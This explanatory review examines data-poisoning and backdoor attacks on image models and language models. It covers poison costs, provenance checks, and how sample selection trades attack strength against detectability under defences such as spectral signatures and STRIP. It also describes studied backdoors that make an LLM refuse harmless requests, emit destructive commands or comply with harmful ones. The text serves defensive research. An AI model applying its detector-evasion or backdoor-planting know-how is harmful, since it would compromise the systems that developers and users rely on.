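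The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that attempts are free. With a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts for 250 documents to survive. An additional filter that removes 90% of the poison raises this to 1.9 million attempts, and one that removes 99% raises it to 19 million. If each attempt cost one cent (an invented price), the total would rise from $1,900 to $19,000 with the first filter or $190,000 with the second. Nobody seems to have measured the price of an attempt, so the disagreement is hard to settle. But even if attempts are free, 19 million would be much harder to hide from the websites that receive them.

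### Integrity checks, delayed snapshots and provenance records

A filter that catches some of the poison forces the attacker to plant more, but some safeguards can completely block one way of poisoning a dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the maintainer lists it. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers also publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard images that no longer match. Six of the ten datasets adopted these checks.

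Harmless changes, such as resizing an image or saving it in another format, also change the hash, so a strict check throws away good data. A hash check also can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

Other datasets are snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, so a malicious edit could enter the snapshot before a moderator removes it. Carlini and colleagues suggested taking snapshots in a random order, or holding new content back until trusted moderators have had time to act. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so even a short delay should keep most of it out of the snapshot. A delay wouldn't help against an edit that looks reasonable to the moderators.

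Provenance records show where each piece of data came from. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or flag them for closer inspection. Developers could also treat visitors' text separately from a page's main text, and compare successive snapshots to find newly added visitor text. These measures would also discard some legitimate text. *WAPP* similarly filters out untrusted traffic before learning rules for its firewall.

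Provenance is most useful before training. *TARE* considers a developer who discovers the poison later and wants to return to a version of the model saved before the poison entered training. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered evenly through the training data, the first appears on average after only 0.4% of training, so the developer would have to start again almost from the beginning.

### Does cheap in the laboratory mean cheap in the world?

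*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) doubts that most attackers could access the training data of language models. It points out that developers control this data carefully, with restricted access and encryption, and asks researchers for more evidence of how an attacker would change it. Graf and colleagues have now supplied some of that evidence for web text. The objection is stronger for a private fine-tuning set, which an outsider may have no way to reach.

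Uncertain placement also makes careful selection less useful. The selection methods choose a whole set of examples and assume that all of them reach the training data. In one experiment by Muhamed and colleagues, a set built one example at a time had an ASR of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. If each of the four has a 90% chance of reaching the training data, the full set gets there only 66% of the time. At the success rates estimated for web text, it would almost never arrive complete. An attacker on the open web is therefore better off with a method that works for any 250 documents, like the one Souly and colleagues used, than with a carefully selected set.

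Even that method might fail if the developer has a language model rewrite web text before training on it, as some do. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed unnatural poison, including the kind meant to make a model produce nonsense, which is the kind used in the 250 documents. About two thirds of planted claims survived, because they read like ordinary text. The calculation that combines 250 documents with a 0.13% success rate is therefore too optimistic if the victim rewrites its data.

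Later training can also undo some of the poisoning's effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on data that included text favouring one brand over another. In their largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary instruction training. The poisoning produced a general bias rather than a backdoor, and a backdoor might last longer.

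Laboratory experiments give a fair idea of what an attack requires when the attacker already has access, such as a dishonest supplier or a user who enrols their own face. An outsider must also place the poisoned samples in the victim's training data, and the difficulty and expense of doing so vary enormously between victims. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they thought the neglected problem of placement might be one reason.

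## Whether hidden, cheap and effective pull against each other

Research on efficient selection suggests that an attacker who chooses poisoned samples well needs fewer of them, which makes the attack both less work and harder to detect. Li, Xia and colleagues developed an improved search that needed 50% to 65% fewer poisoned samples than random selection when the proxy model matched the victim model. They wrote that this "definitely increases the stealthiness of backdoor attacks".

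They are right about random audits but may be wrong about detectors that compare samples with one another, because the samples that plant a backdoor most efficiently may also stand out most. He, Xing and colleagues made this argument in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* and proposed a rule that picks nearly the opposite samples.

### Two rules that pick different samples

Suppose a model sorts photographs into horses and dogs, and its features place each photograph on a line. The horses are spread evenly from −18 to −10 and the dogs from −4 to 4. The decision boundary, the point where the model's output changes, lies halfway across the gap, at −7. The trigger moves any photograph 5 units towards the dogs. The attacker poisons one horse by adding the trigger and changing its label to "dog", which moves the boundary to halfway between that sample and the nearest clean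 horse.

| Poisoned horse | Position with trigger | New boundary | Triggered horses labelled "dog" | Distance from the centre of the dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −7 | 25% | – |
| Edge of its class (−10) | −5 | −7.5 | 31% | 5 |
| Centre of its class (−14) | −9 | −9.5 | 56% | 9 |

The central horse moves the boundary furthest and gives the stronger attack, but it is also furthest from the class whose label it has. A horse even further away, at −17, would not be useful, because the trigger would move it only to −12, among the clean horses, and a model that tolerates a few errors would ignore its odd label.

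This is a one-dimensional version of an analysis by He and colleagues, who place each class in a disc of radius r. The squared distance between the poisoned sample and the target class, in units of that class's spread, approaches

4‖x′‖² / r²,

where x′ is the poisoned sample's position relative to the centre of the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) without a defence rises with

t cos θ − ½‖x′ − μ‖ − ½r.

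Here t is the strength of the trigger, μ is the centre of the sample's original class, and θ is the angle between the trigger's direction and the line from μ to x′. Choosing a sample closer to the target class lowers both quantities, which makes the sample harder to detect but weakens the attack.

The distance score favours samples like the central horse. If a model gives one horse 99% for horse and 1% for dog, and another 55% and 45%, their distance scores are 1.40 and 0.78, so the attacker keeps the first. The boundary rule from He and colleagues keeps a photograph only if the probabilities of its own class and the target class differ by no more than a threshold, such as 0.2. The differences here are 0.98 and 0.10, so this rule keeps the second. The two rules aren't exact opposites, because the distance score uses a poisoned proxy's output on the triggered image, while the boundary rule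 uses a clean proxy's output on the original.

Efficient selection can still make the poison harder to detect if it reduces the number of poisoned samples enough. The signal that activation clustering and spectral signatures measure grows with the poisoned share of the class times the squared gap between poisoned and clean samples. Halving the poison set therefore makes it no easier to detect if the gap grows by less than about 41%. In the example, moving from the central horse to the edge cuts the squared gap from 81 to 25, which reduces the signal as much as removing over two thirds of the poison.

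### What boundary samples gain

He and colleagues found that, inside backdoored CIFAR-10 models, randomly chosen poisoned samples mostly formed their own cluster outside the target class. Most randomly chosen photographs lie near the centre of their own class, and the closer a photograph was to that centre, the further it ended up from the target class after poisoning.

They then poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels and trained models under spectral signatures and three other defences. STRIP disturbs each sample and checks how the model's answer changes. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolates the 1% of samples that the model fits most easily and makes the model unlearn them. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. The table gives the ASR that He and colleagues measured for a patch and a faint blended image, with samples chosen at random, by filtering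 and updating (F&U), or near the boundary.

| Defence | Patch, random | Patch, F&U | Patch, boundary | Blended, random | Blended, F&U | Blended, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.5% | 4.7% | 20.2% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| STRIP | 0.4% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 54.7% | 57.2% | 60.6% |
| ABL | 16.8% | 17.3% | 31.3% | 57.2% | 55.1% | 65.7% |
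| Neural Cleanse | 1.1% | 13.5% | 24.6% | 82.5% | 83.7% | 81.7% |

Boundary samples had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) without a defence and the highest in seven of the eight defended comparisons, as the theory predicts. But the patch attack still failed at least two thirds of the time under every defence, so boundary samples don't help an attacker who needs an ASR of 90%. The trigger mattered more than the choice of samples, since randomly chosen images with a blended trigger had a higher ASR under every defence than boundary images with a patch.

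A trigger that evades one defence may not evade another. With random samples, a patch attack designed to avoid detection kept an ASR of 93% under spectral signatures but only 2% under Neural Cleanse. Tajalli and colleagues found the same pattern more widely when they measured the traces of attacks in images, in a model's internal features and in its parameters. Attacks that left little trace in one of these often left an obvious trace in another, and few left little trace in all three.

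An attacker can compromise by mixing boundary images with random ones. When He and colleagues replaced 30 of the 100 boundary images with random ones, the patch attack's undefended ASR rose from 93.6% to 98.5%, and its ASR under each of four defences fell by only about three points. With 50 images and the strictest threshold, the images were too close to the boundary, and the ASR dropped both with and without defences.

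Finding boundary samples also takes fairly little compute. The attacker trains one clean proxy for 60 epochs, a tenth of the 600 that filtering and updating uses, and can reuse the chosen samples with a different trigger because the selection rule uses only clean images. But the rule needs plenty of candidates. Under three defences, the patch attack had an ASR of 13% to 16% with access to a tenth of the dataset, but only 7% to 9% with access to a hundredth. Part of that drop may be because the poison set also shrank, from 500 images to 50.

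The model with boundary patches was also more accurate on ordinary images, scoring 95.1% against 92.5% for the one with random patches. A clean model scored 95.5%. It seems odd that 100 random images would lower accuracy by three points when Yang and colleagues saw almost no loss from 20, so this benefit of boundary patches needs another test.

### Whether efficient sets survive defences

Few researchers have tested the efficient methods this way. In 2025, Wu, Sun and colleagues still criticized work on sample selection for overlooking its effect on stealth. The two main results appear to conflict. Li, Xia and colleagues report that sets chosen by filtering and updating withstand defences better than random sets. Li, Sun and colleagues, who devised the similarity method, acknowledge that it does not significantly improve on filtering and updating against defences.

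These statements are compatible, because the first compares filtering and updating with random selection and the second compares it with another selection method. Li, Sun and colleagues' results support both. They poisoned 1% of Tiny-ImageNet and tested SCALE-UP, a detector that amplifies an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. The table shows their ASR with no defense and under SCALE-UP.

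| Trigger | Random | Filtering and updating | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint blended image | 86.4% → 59.2% | 92.9% → 66.1% | 94.8% → 68.5% |
| Warping | 81.3% → 28.5% | 87.7% → 38.4% | 89.3% → 41.5% |
| Varies by sample | 76.4% → 23.3% | 83.8% → 31.6% | 86.1% → 33.7% |

Both selected sets beat random ones under the defence. But for the blended trigger, SCALE-UP took away 27 points from the random set and 26 to 27 from the selected ones, and for the trigger that varies by sample it took away 52 to 53 from all three. Most of the lead was there before the defence. The selected sets were stronger, and there is little sign that they were better hidden, except perhaps with warping, where they lost three to five points less. (The subtraction is approximate, since the undefended figures average over several kinds of data augmentation.)

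He and colleagues tested filtering and updating as a rival method, so their results are a useful check on it. It beat random selection under all four defences with the patch, but with the blended image the differences were at most 2.5 points and sometimes favoured random selection. The patch result doesn't settle whether the selected samples were better hidden, because they may have made the attack stronger instead. Both patch attacks had an ASR of 99.9% without a defence, which is too close to the maximum to reveal even a large difference in strength.

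#### Detectors and poisoning rates

The choice of detector probably explains some of the differences between studies. SCALE-UP checks each image using the model's predictions on altered copies of it, so a sample's distance from the rest of its class should matter less than it does for spectral signatures. Using a boundary set might therefore do little to help an attack evade SCALE-UP, but nobody seems to have tested this.

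The poisoning rates also differ. He and colleagues used 100 images in their main comparison, while 1% of Tiny-ImageNet is 1,000 images. When they raised the number of boundary images from 50 to 500, the ASR under three defences rose by only five to eight points. They suspect a larger set has to include images further from the boundary, which are easier to detect.

More poison can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the defence. *BackdoorBench* suggests that a high poisoning rate spreads the backdoor over more neurons, which makes it harder to remove by deleting neurons. But in its tests of a clean-label attack, fine-tuning could remove much of the backdoor once the rate was high enough.

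#### Correct labels

When poisoned samples keep their correct labels, the efficient ones are the hard samples from the target class, so an attacker who wants efficiency also picks samples near the boundary. Kirci and Gursoy selected texts that a model misclassified or classified with low confidence. This raised the ASR of an attack that inserts a sentence into film reviews from 10% to at least 55%.

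They conclude that selection doesn't harm stealth, because clean accuracy barely changed, but clean accuracy doesn't measure how easily someone could find the poisoned texts. A dog that looks somewhat like a horse is unusual among dogs, so a detector that looks for outliers should find it more easily than a typical dog. If so, boundary samples are harder to detect than average when their labels are wrong, but easier when their labels are correct.

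The evidence on whether these goals conflict is poor. He and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defense against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack and found that the attack success rate stayed at about 87% however they chose the samples. Khaddaj and colleagues had found almost the reverse, with spectral signatures stopping a clean-label attack and doing little against dirty-label ones. Khaddaj and colleagues used poisoning rates at least seven times higher, which might explain some of the disagreement. He and colleagues also took their poisoned images from a source class instead of the target class, which is unusual for a clean-label attack.

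### Which goals conflict

**Hidden and effective** goals conflict, to a degree that depends on the setting. Using boundary images lowered undefended ASR by a few points. The trade-off was much larger in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which covers organisations that train a model together while each holds different features of the same records. The study scored how unusual each sample looked, then measured how often a malicious sample scored as more unusual than an ordinary one. This happened close to 100% of the time for effective attacks and 60% to 70% of the time for attacks with an ASR below 20%, where guessing gives 50%. Participants in such a system have more control than a data-only attacker, so the exact numbers may not apply to data-only attacks.

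Using few samples also conflicts with using a faint trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model with a trigger detector, the trigger strength needed for a given ASR scales as the poisoned fraction to the power −1/4, and the models they trained followed this law. Halving the poison set therefore requires a trigger about 19% stronger, which lowers the PSNR of the poisoned images by about 1.5 decibels. Cutting the set to a tenth lowers it by 5 decibels. Accepting a more visible trigger to use fewer samples makes sense for an attacker who expects a random audit, but not for one who expects somebody to look closely at every image.

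Dirty-label attacks on images can usually be both cheap and effective, as with the coverage method. The two goals conflict for language models, where Muhamed and colleagues' compute-intensive search raised the attack success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that estimate each sample's influence.

Using fewer poisoned samples makes a backdoor attack both better hidden and cheaper. The two goals conflict once the attacker has to make each sample less conspicuous, for example by keeping its label correct.

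The 20 images chosen by coverage are the best candidate for a set that meets every goal, but whether they are well hidden is an open question. They are typical photographs, which He and colleagues' measurements suggest are the easiest to detect. However, they make up only 0.4% of the target class, and at that share the guarantee for spectral signatures needs a gap of about 39σ, compared with 17σ for 100 images. Yang and colleagues compared coverage with six other ways of choosing samples, but not with the boundary rule.

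Researchers could settle this with a fairly small experiment. They would choose sets of 20, 100 and 500 CIFAR-10 images in four ways (at random, by distance score, by coverage and near the boundary), using two triggers and five random seeds. For each of the 120 poison sets, they would record the ASR and the share of the poison that each detector flags at a fixed false-alarm rate. The ASR after a defence can't replace that share, because it depends on both how strong the set is and how well hidden it is.

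The comparison should then use sets with the same undefended ASR, whatever their size. If 20 coverage images reach the same ASR as 100 boundary images and detectors flag no larger a share of them, the claim that one small set can meet every goal holds for dirty-label images. If detectors flag most of the 20 and few of the 100, the attacker has to choose between a small set and a hidden one. At 8.7 seconds an epoch and $2 an hour, training a model for 200 epochs on each set, and again after filtering, would cost about $230. Repeating this with correct labels would roughly double the cost, and would also test whether images near the boundary become easier to detect.

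## What defenders should assume when they test

A defence that removes one poison set may miss another of the same size, and the attacker chooses which one the defender faces. Yet many evaluations draw the poisoned samples at random. This is a fair test against an attacker who also picks at random, but it can badly underestimate the threat from one who selects samples deliberately.

### How much the choice of poison set matters

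Muhamed and colleagues found the 3% to 80% range by changing only the poison set in tests on the language model LLaMA-3-8B. They planted three backdoors, which made the model refuse harmless requests, answer with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests.

Both ends of that range appear to come from the refusal backdoor, with nine poisoned examples and 900 clean ones. Random sets averaged 20%. The 80% set came from the researchers' own search, which uses the results of earlier trial runs. The sets at the bottom did worse than random ones, even though they came from an influence method, which selects the examples it estimates would help the attack most.

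Most of the comparisons used smaller versions of the three tasks, with two to five poisoned examples and 100 or 200 clean ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on test prompts that were not used to choose the sets.

| How the poison set was chosen | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average set) | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
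| At random (best set) | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Strongest influence method for each task | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| One influence method with more trials | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| The new search | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The search beat the strongest influence methods by 30 points on average, but it used 1,500 trial runs and they used ten. With equal numbers of runs, the gain was 21 points, and the influence method did no better on average than the best of 1,500 random sets.

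The average of a few random sets is an especially poor guide. On the small refusal task, 82% of random sets had an ASR of zero, so an evaluator who tried five would have a 37% chance of seeing no successful attack. Results were similar for a shopping agent trained to buy one expensive pair of shoes. Among 750 random pairs of poisoned examples, the median ASR was 0%, but the top 5% of pairs reached at least 66% and the best reached 84%. Someone who tested ten random pairs would miss that top 5% about 60% of the time.

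Evaluators can do better without a search by reporting the highest ASR from many random sets as well as the average. On the full-size tasks, random sets had an average ASR of 28%, while the best of 120 random sets averaged 52%. The search reached 69% with about the same amount of computing. The best random set therefore closes more than half of the gap between the random average and the search result.

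Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a search costs $75 to $150, which covers about 76 hours on one graphics processor for one small task. Nearly all of that time goes to 1,500 trial runs of about three minutes each. A full-size run takes about 40 minutes, so 1,500 of them would take 1,000 hours. The researchers avoided this by searching on the small task and then running only about ten full-size trials.

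The spread would probably be smaller in many real attacks. The researchers used the fewest poisoned examples that gave a noticeable attack success rate, because selection matters most at that level. An attacker who can add ten times as many may do well with random ones. For dirty-label attacks on images, the best selection method in Yang and colleagues' comparison beat random selection by only 13 points on average. Tests with random sets are therefore most misleading when the attacker can add only a few samples.

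### Why scores for single samples don't add up

Influence methods usually score a set by adding up the scores of its members. That works only if each sample contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set. For a set of two samples, the ASR is

R = c + a₁ + a₂ + b₁₂,

where c is the ASR without poison, a₁ and a₂ are what each sample adds by itself, and b₁₂ is the interaction between them. Adding up scores leaves out b₁₂.

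In an invented example, c is zero, and samples A, B and C have ASRs of 30%, 28% and 10% when the attacker uses each one alone. A and B are near-duplicates, while C teaches the model to respond to the trigger in a different kind of request.

| Pair | Sum of the two scores | Actual ASR | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58% | 32% | −26 points |
| A and C | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

An attacker who ranks the samples by score picks A and B and gets the weaker backdoor. An evaluator who uses the same ranking to estimate the worst case also gets the weaker backdoor.

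Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, worked out when two training examples overlap. For a simple classifier with two labels, 0 and 1, the interaction depends on

κ = (p₁ − y₁)(p₂ − y₂) × (similarity of the two inputs),

where y is an example's label and p is the probability the model gives to label 1. A positive κ means that the two examples together lower the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects.

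If two similar poisoned samples have the target label 1 and the model gives that label a probability of only 10%, both errors are −0.9. Their product is 0.81, so the samples are largely redundant. If one of them had the label 0 instead, its error would be 0.1 and the product −0.09, so the two would complement each other slightly. The samples in a poison set usually share one target, so similar ones tend to be redundant. A clean photograph of a horse and a nearly identical one with the trigger and the label "dog" would complement each other, since the trigger is the main difference between them.

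*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proved that picking samples by individual influence can fail even in linear regression.

Muhamed and colleagues saw strong interactions between examples in the small refusal task. The four examples that worked best individually had an ASR of 49% together, compared with 76% for four examples chosen to work as a group. Four copies of the single best example had an ASR of 0%. In another test, on a much smaller language model, they gave an influence method 50,000 candidates instead of 900. It found sets with higher total scores, but the ASR fell from 36% to 16%.

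Interactions explain only part of these failures, because the individual scores were also wrong. For the compliance backdoor, none of the influence method's top 25 examples was among the 25 that worked best alone. The researchers also fitted a linear formula, based on the average features of a set's examples, to the results of about 500 trial runs. This formula can't represent interactions, but it picked out strong sets about as well as their more flexible model on two of the three tasks. Learning from real trial runs therefore seems to matter more than modelling interactions, and the researchers say much the same in an appendix.

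### Averages can also hide easy and hard targets

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in poisoning attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image. Papers on these attacks usually report the average success rate over randomly chosen images.

The researchers attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but few attacks had a rate close to that: 59% succeeded in all eight runs, and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

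They could predict much of this variation without attacking anything. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly throughout training. The attack worked 47% of the time on the 50 planes that the models classified correctly most often, compared with 94% on the 50 they classified correctly least often. The final model's confidence could not replace this measure, because some planes that it classified with near-perfect confidence were still easy targets. The prediction failed on Tiny-ImageNet, possibly because the models there were undertrained.

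Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest targets, which they call the worst case. These are the worst case for the attacker, but a defender should worry more about the easiest targets, because an attacker who can choose will pick those. Xu and colleagues do suggest that defenders use the same ranking of targets by difficulty to decide which inputs to protect first.

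They leave out backdoors, on the grounds that the difficulty there depends largely on the trigger. But an ASR is also an average. In the running example, an ASR of 80% could mean that the red square works on 80% of the photographs in every class, or that it works on 90% of them in eight classes and never on trucks. Reporting the ASR for each class would distinguish these cases without extra testing.

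### What an evaluation should report

A sound evaluation of a model or a defence would report:

- the number of poisoned samples as well as the poisoning rate
- the average, the spread and the highest ASR over many poison sets
- how the attacker chose each set, and how much computing that took
- what the attacker knows and controls
- what screening the data went through, and how much of the poison got past it
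- how many clean samples the defence removes, how it affects an unpoisoned model, and how long it takes to run
- the ASR of an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it

Fendley and colleagues recorded several of these items for the papers they reviewed. They also recorded whether the backdoor survives further training, which belongs on the list too.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 58% of them considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, but only nine reported how well hidden the attacks were. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and few gave the defence's running time.

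#### Rates that flatter the defence

Abad and colleagues found that the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. On CIFAR-10 these are 500 and 2,500 images, while the coverage method needs only 20. If the poisoned images lie equally far from the clean ones in both cases, a detector that looks for a separate group within a class gets a signal about 56 times as strong from 2,500 mislabelled images as from 20. A detector that passes a test at 5% may therefore miss the smaller set entirely.

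Testing only at low poisoning rates can also be a mistake. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* accepts tests at 5% or below when the attacker is an outsider, but notes that these tests provide little evidence about attacks by a malicious model builder. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluation also states what access the attacker has.

Low rates make false positives far more important too. Suppose a filter catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

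| Dataset | Poisoned samples | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images | 2,500 | 2,375 | 475 |
| 50,000 images | 20 | 19 | 500 |
| 100 million documents | 250 | about 238 | about 1 million |

In the first row, five out of six flagged images are poisoned, and a reviewer could check them all. In the last row, only about one in 4,200 flagged documents is poisoned, so nobody could use the flags to find out whether an attack had taken place. The developer could still delete everything the filter flags, and losing 1% of the documents might be acceptable.

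#### The cost of a defence when nothing is wrong

Most datasets are presumably not poisoned, so users will usually apply a defence to a clean model and have to accept any harm it does to that model. Benchmarks typically measure how much accuracy a poisoned model loses when the defence repairs it, rather than the harm to clean models.

*TARE* reports that the configuration files for three of the attacks in BackdoorBench never lower the learning rate during training, so the poisoned models end up less accurate than they should be. A defence that retrains such a model also completes its training, and so seems to improve accuracy. When the researchers applied three such defences to practically unpoisoned models trained with this schedule, accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average. After they changed only the schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

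As a remedy, *TARE* proposes training a twin of each poisoned model, with the same settings but almost no poison, and running the defence on both. The twins contained up to ten poisoned images because the benchmark doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. On one standard attack, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.7 points. The eighth, anti-backdoor learning, ruined most of the twins, presumably because the samples it unlearns in a clean dataset are just easy photographs.

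How much a defence lowers accuracy depends on how much clean data the defender has. One defence that removes neurons and then retrains the model lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data to retrain on, but by only 0.3 points with all of it. Results from two papers that don't state this amount can't be compared.

Results on small datasets may not carry over to larger ones. Abad and colleagues ran about 2,800 successful experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing. On ImageNet, only one of the defences they tested removed the backdoors while keeping the model useful. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. A defence that passes a hard test can still fail an easy one. One defence left a simple visible patch with an attack success rate of 94%, so evaluators should test old attacks as well as new ones.

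### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once somebody designs an attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found this with 12 defences against malicious prompts, rather than data poisoning. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

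How much defenders should assume the attacker knows is debatable. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defence that monitors how an incoming prompt changes a language model's response to a harmful test question (the probe). When the attacker knew the exact probe and poisoned the data accordingly, the detector scored 42% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The researchers call this setting unrealistic because a defender can choose from an almost endless supply of probes and keep the choice secret.

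They have a point, since a password also fails against someone who knows it. But defenders then have to treat the probe like a password, choosing it unpredictably and replacing it if it leaks. The most informative test would be against an attacker who knows how the defence works but has to guess the probe. If an evaluation gives separate results for an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, one who knows the method, and one who also knows the probe, readers can decide which is realistic for them.

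The evaluator should also measure what the attacker loses by adapting. For example, the adapted attack that got 99% of its poison past TraceGuard barely worked even without a filter. Reporting only the share of poison that got through would have made a successful defence look like a failure.

Muhamed and colleagues didn't test their strongest sets against any filter, so their results are a warning about undefended models. It is unknown whether the sets that plant the strongest backdoors in language models are also easier to filter out.

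### Should researchers publish stronger attacks?

Evaluators can run worst-case tests only if strong attacks are available, and attackers can use those attacks too. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that publication does more good than harm. They reason that weak tests make defences look better than they are, and that publishing what an attack requires lets companies plan for realistic attackers. They also note that the weakness already exists, because companies fine-tune models on data they can't fully trust. They released their code but withheld the finished poison sets and the backdoored models.

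Holding those back achieves little if anyone with the code can make a new set for $75 to $150. Developing the method cost far more. The reported experiments used 5,000 to 8,000 processor hours, and unreported ones roughly doubled that. At the same hourly rates, the total comes to between $10,000 and $32,000. An attacker wouldn't have needed to repeat all of that work, but publication still makes the attack cheaper.

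Xu and colleagues face the same objection, because their ranking shows attackers which targets are easy. They reply that attackers could always find this out by trying many attacks, so the ranking saves effort without creating a new ability. This reply is weak, because saving effort can turn an attack that wasn't worth trying into a threat.

The search works best for defenders, which is a better argument for publication. A company testing its own model knows the base model, the training settings and the clean data. An outside attacker may have to guess all three, and sets of examples chosen by the search beat random ones in only 16 of 27 tests on models they weren't designed for. The attacker also has to get every example into the training data, whereas the company can add them directly.

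Publishing the finding that poison sets vary so much seems clearly right, since evaluators can act on it just by testing more sets. Whether to release the code is harder to judge, because giving it first to the companies that sell fine-tuning might have kept most of the benefit with less risk.

### Making an attack too expensive

A defence can succeed without finding every poisoned sample if it makes the attack cost more than it is worth. *Security Without Detection* (2025) applies this idea to small internet-connected devices, where each attempt to break in takes the attacker time and computing. In its main example, 10,000 attempts cost the attacker about $147 and the defender about half a cent.

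For a poisoning attack, the attacker's expected profit is

P × V − C,

where P is the chance that the backdoor works and goes undiscovered, V is what it would then be worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of the attack. A defender can lower P or raise C.

Suppose that P is 50% and V is $10,000, so the attacker expects to gain $5,000 before costs. At the earlier invented price of one cent an attempt, placing 250 poisoned documents in a web corpus costs $1,900, so the attack is worthwhile. A filter that removes 90% of the poison raises that cost to $19,000, and an attacker who still placed all 250 would lose $14,000 on average. If the backdoor were worth $100,000, the attack would be profitable even with the filter. Some attackers, such as a hostile government, may not care about profit.

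A data filter also gives the defender a worse trade-off than the defence for small devices, because the defender has to run it on every clean document and loses some of them. If an evaluation reports how much a defence adds to the attacker's burden, it should also report the burden on the defender.

Defenders can also exploit the attacker's dependence on a complete set of examples. The group of four examples that worked well in the small refusal task did nothing when only the first two were present. If a developer has more data than it needs and trains on a random half, all four will be included only one time in 16. This doesn't require the developer to know that an attack took place.

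The attacker can respond by planting more examples, which takes more work and gives an inspector more to find. This is a much bigger obstacle for someone who can slip only a few examples into a fine-tuning set than for someone who posts text on the web. The web attacker would need about 500 documents in the corpus instead of 250, while the developer would have given up half of its data.
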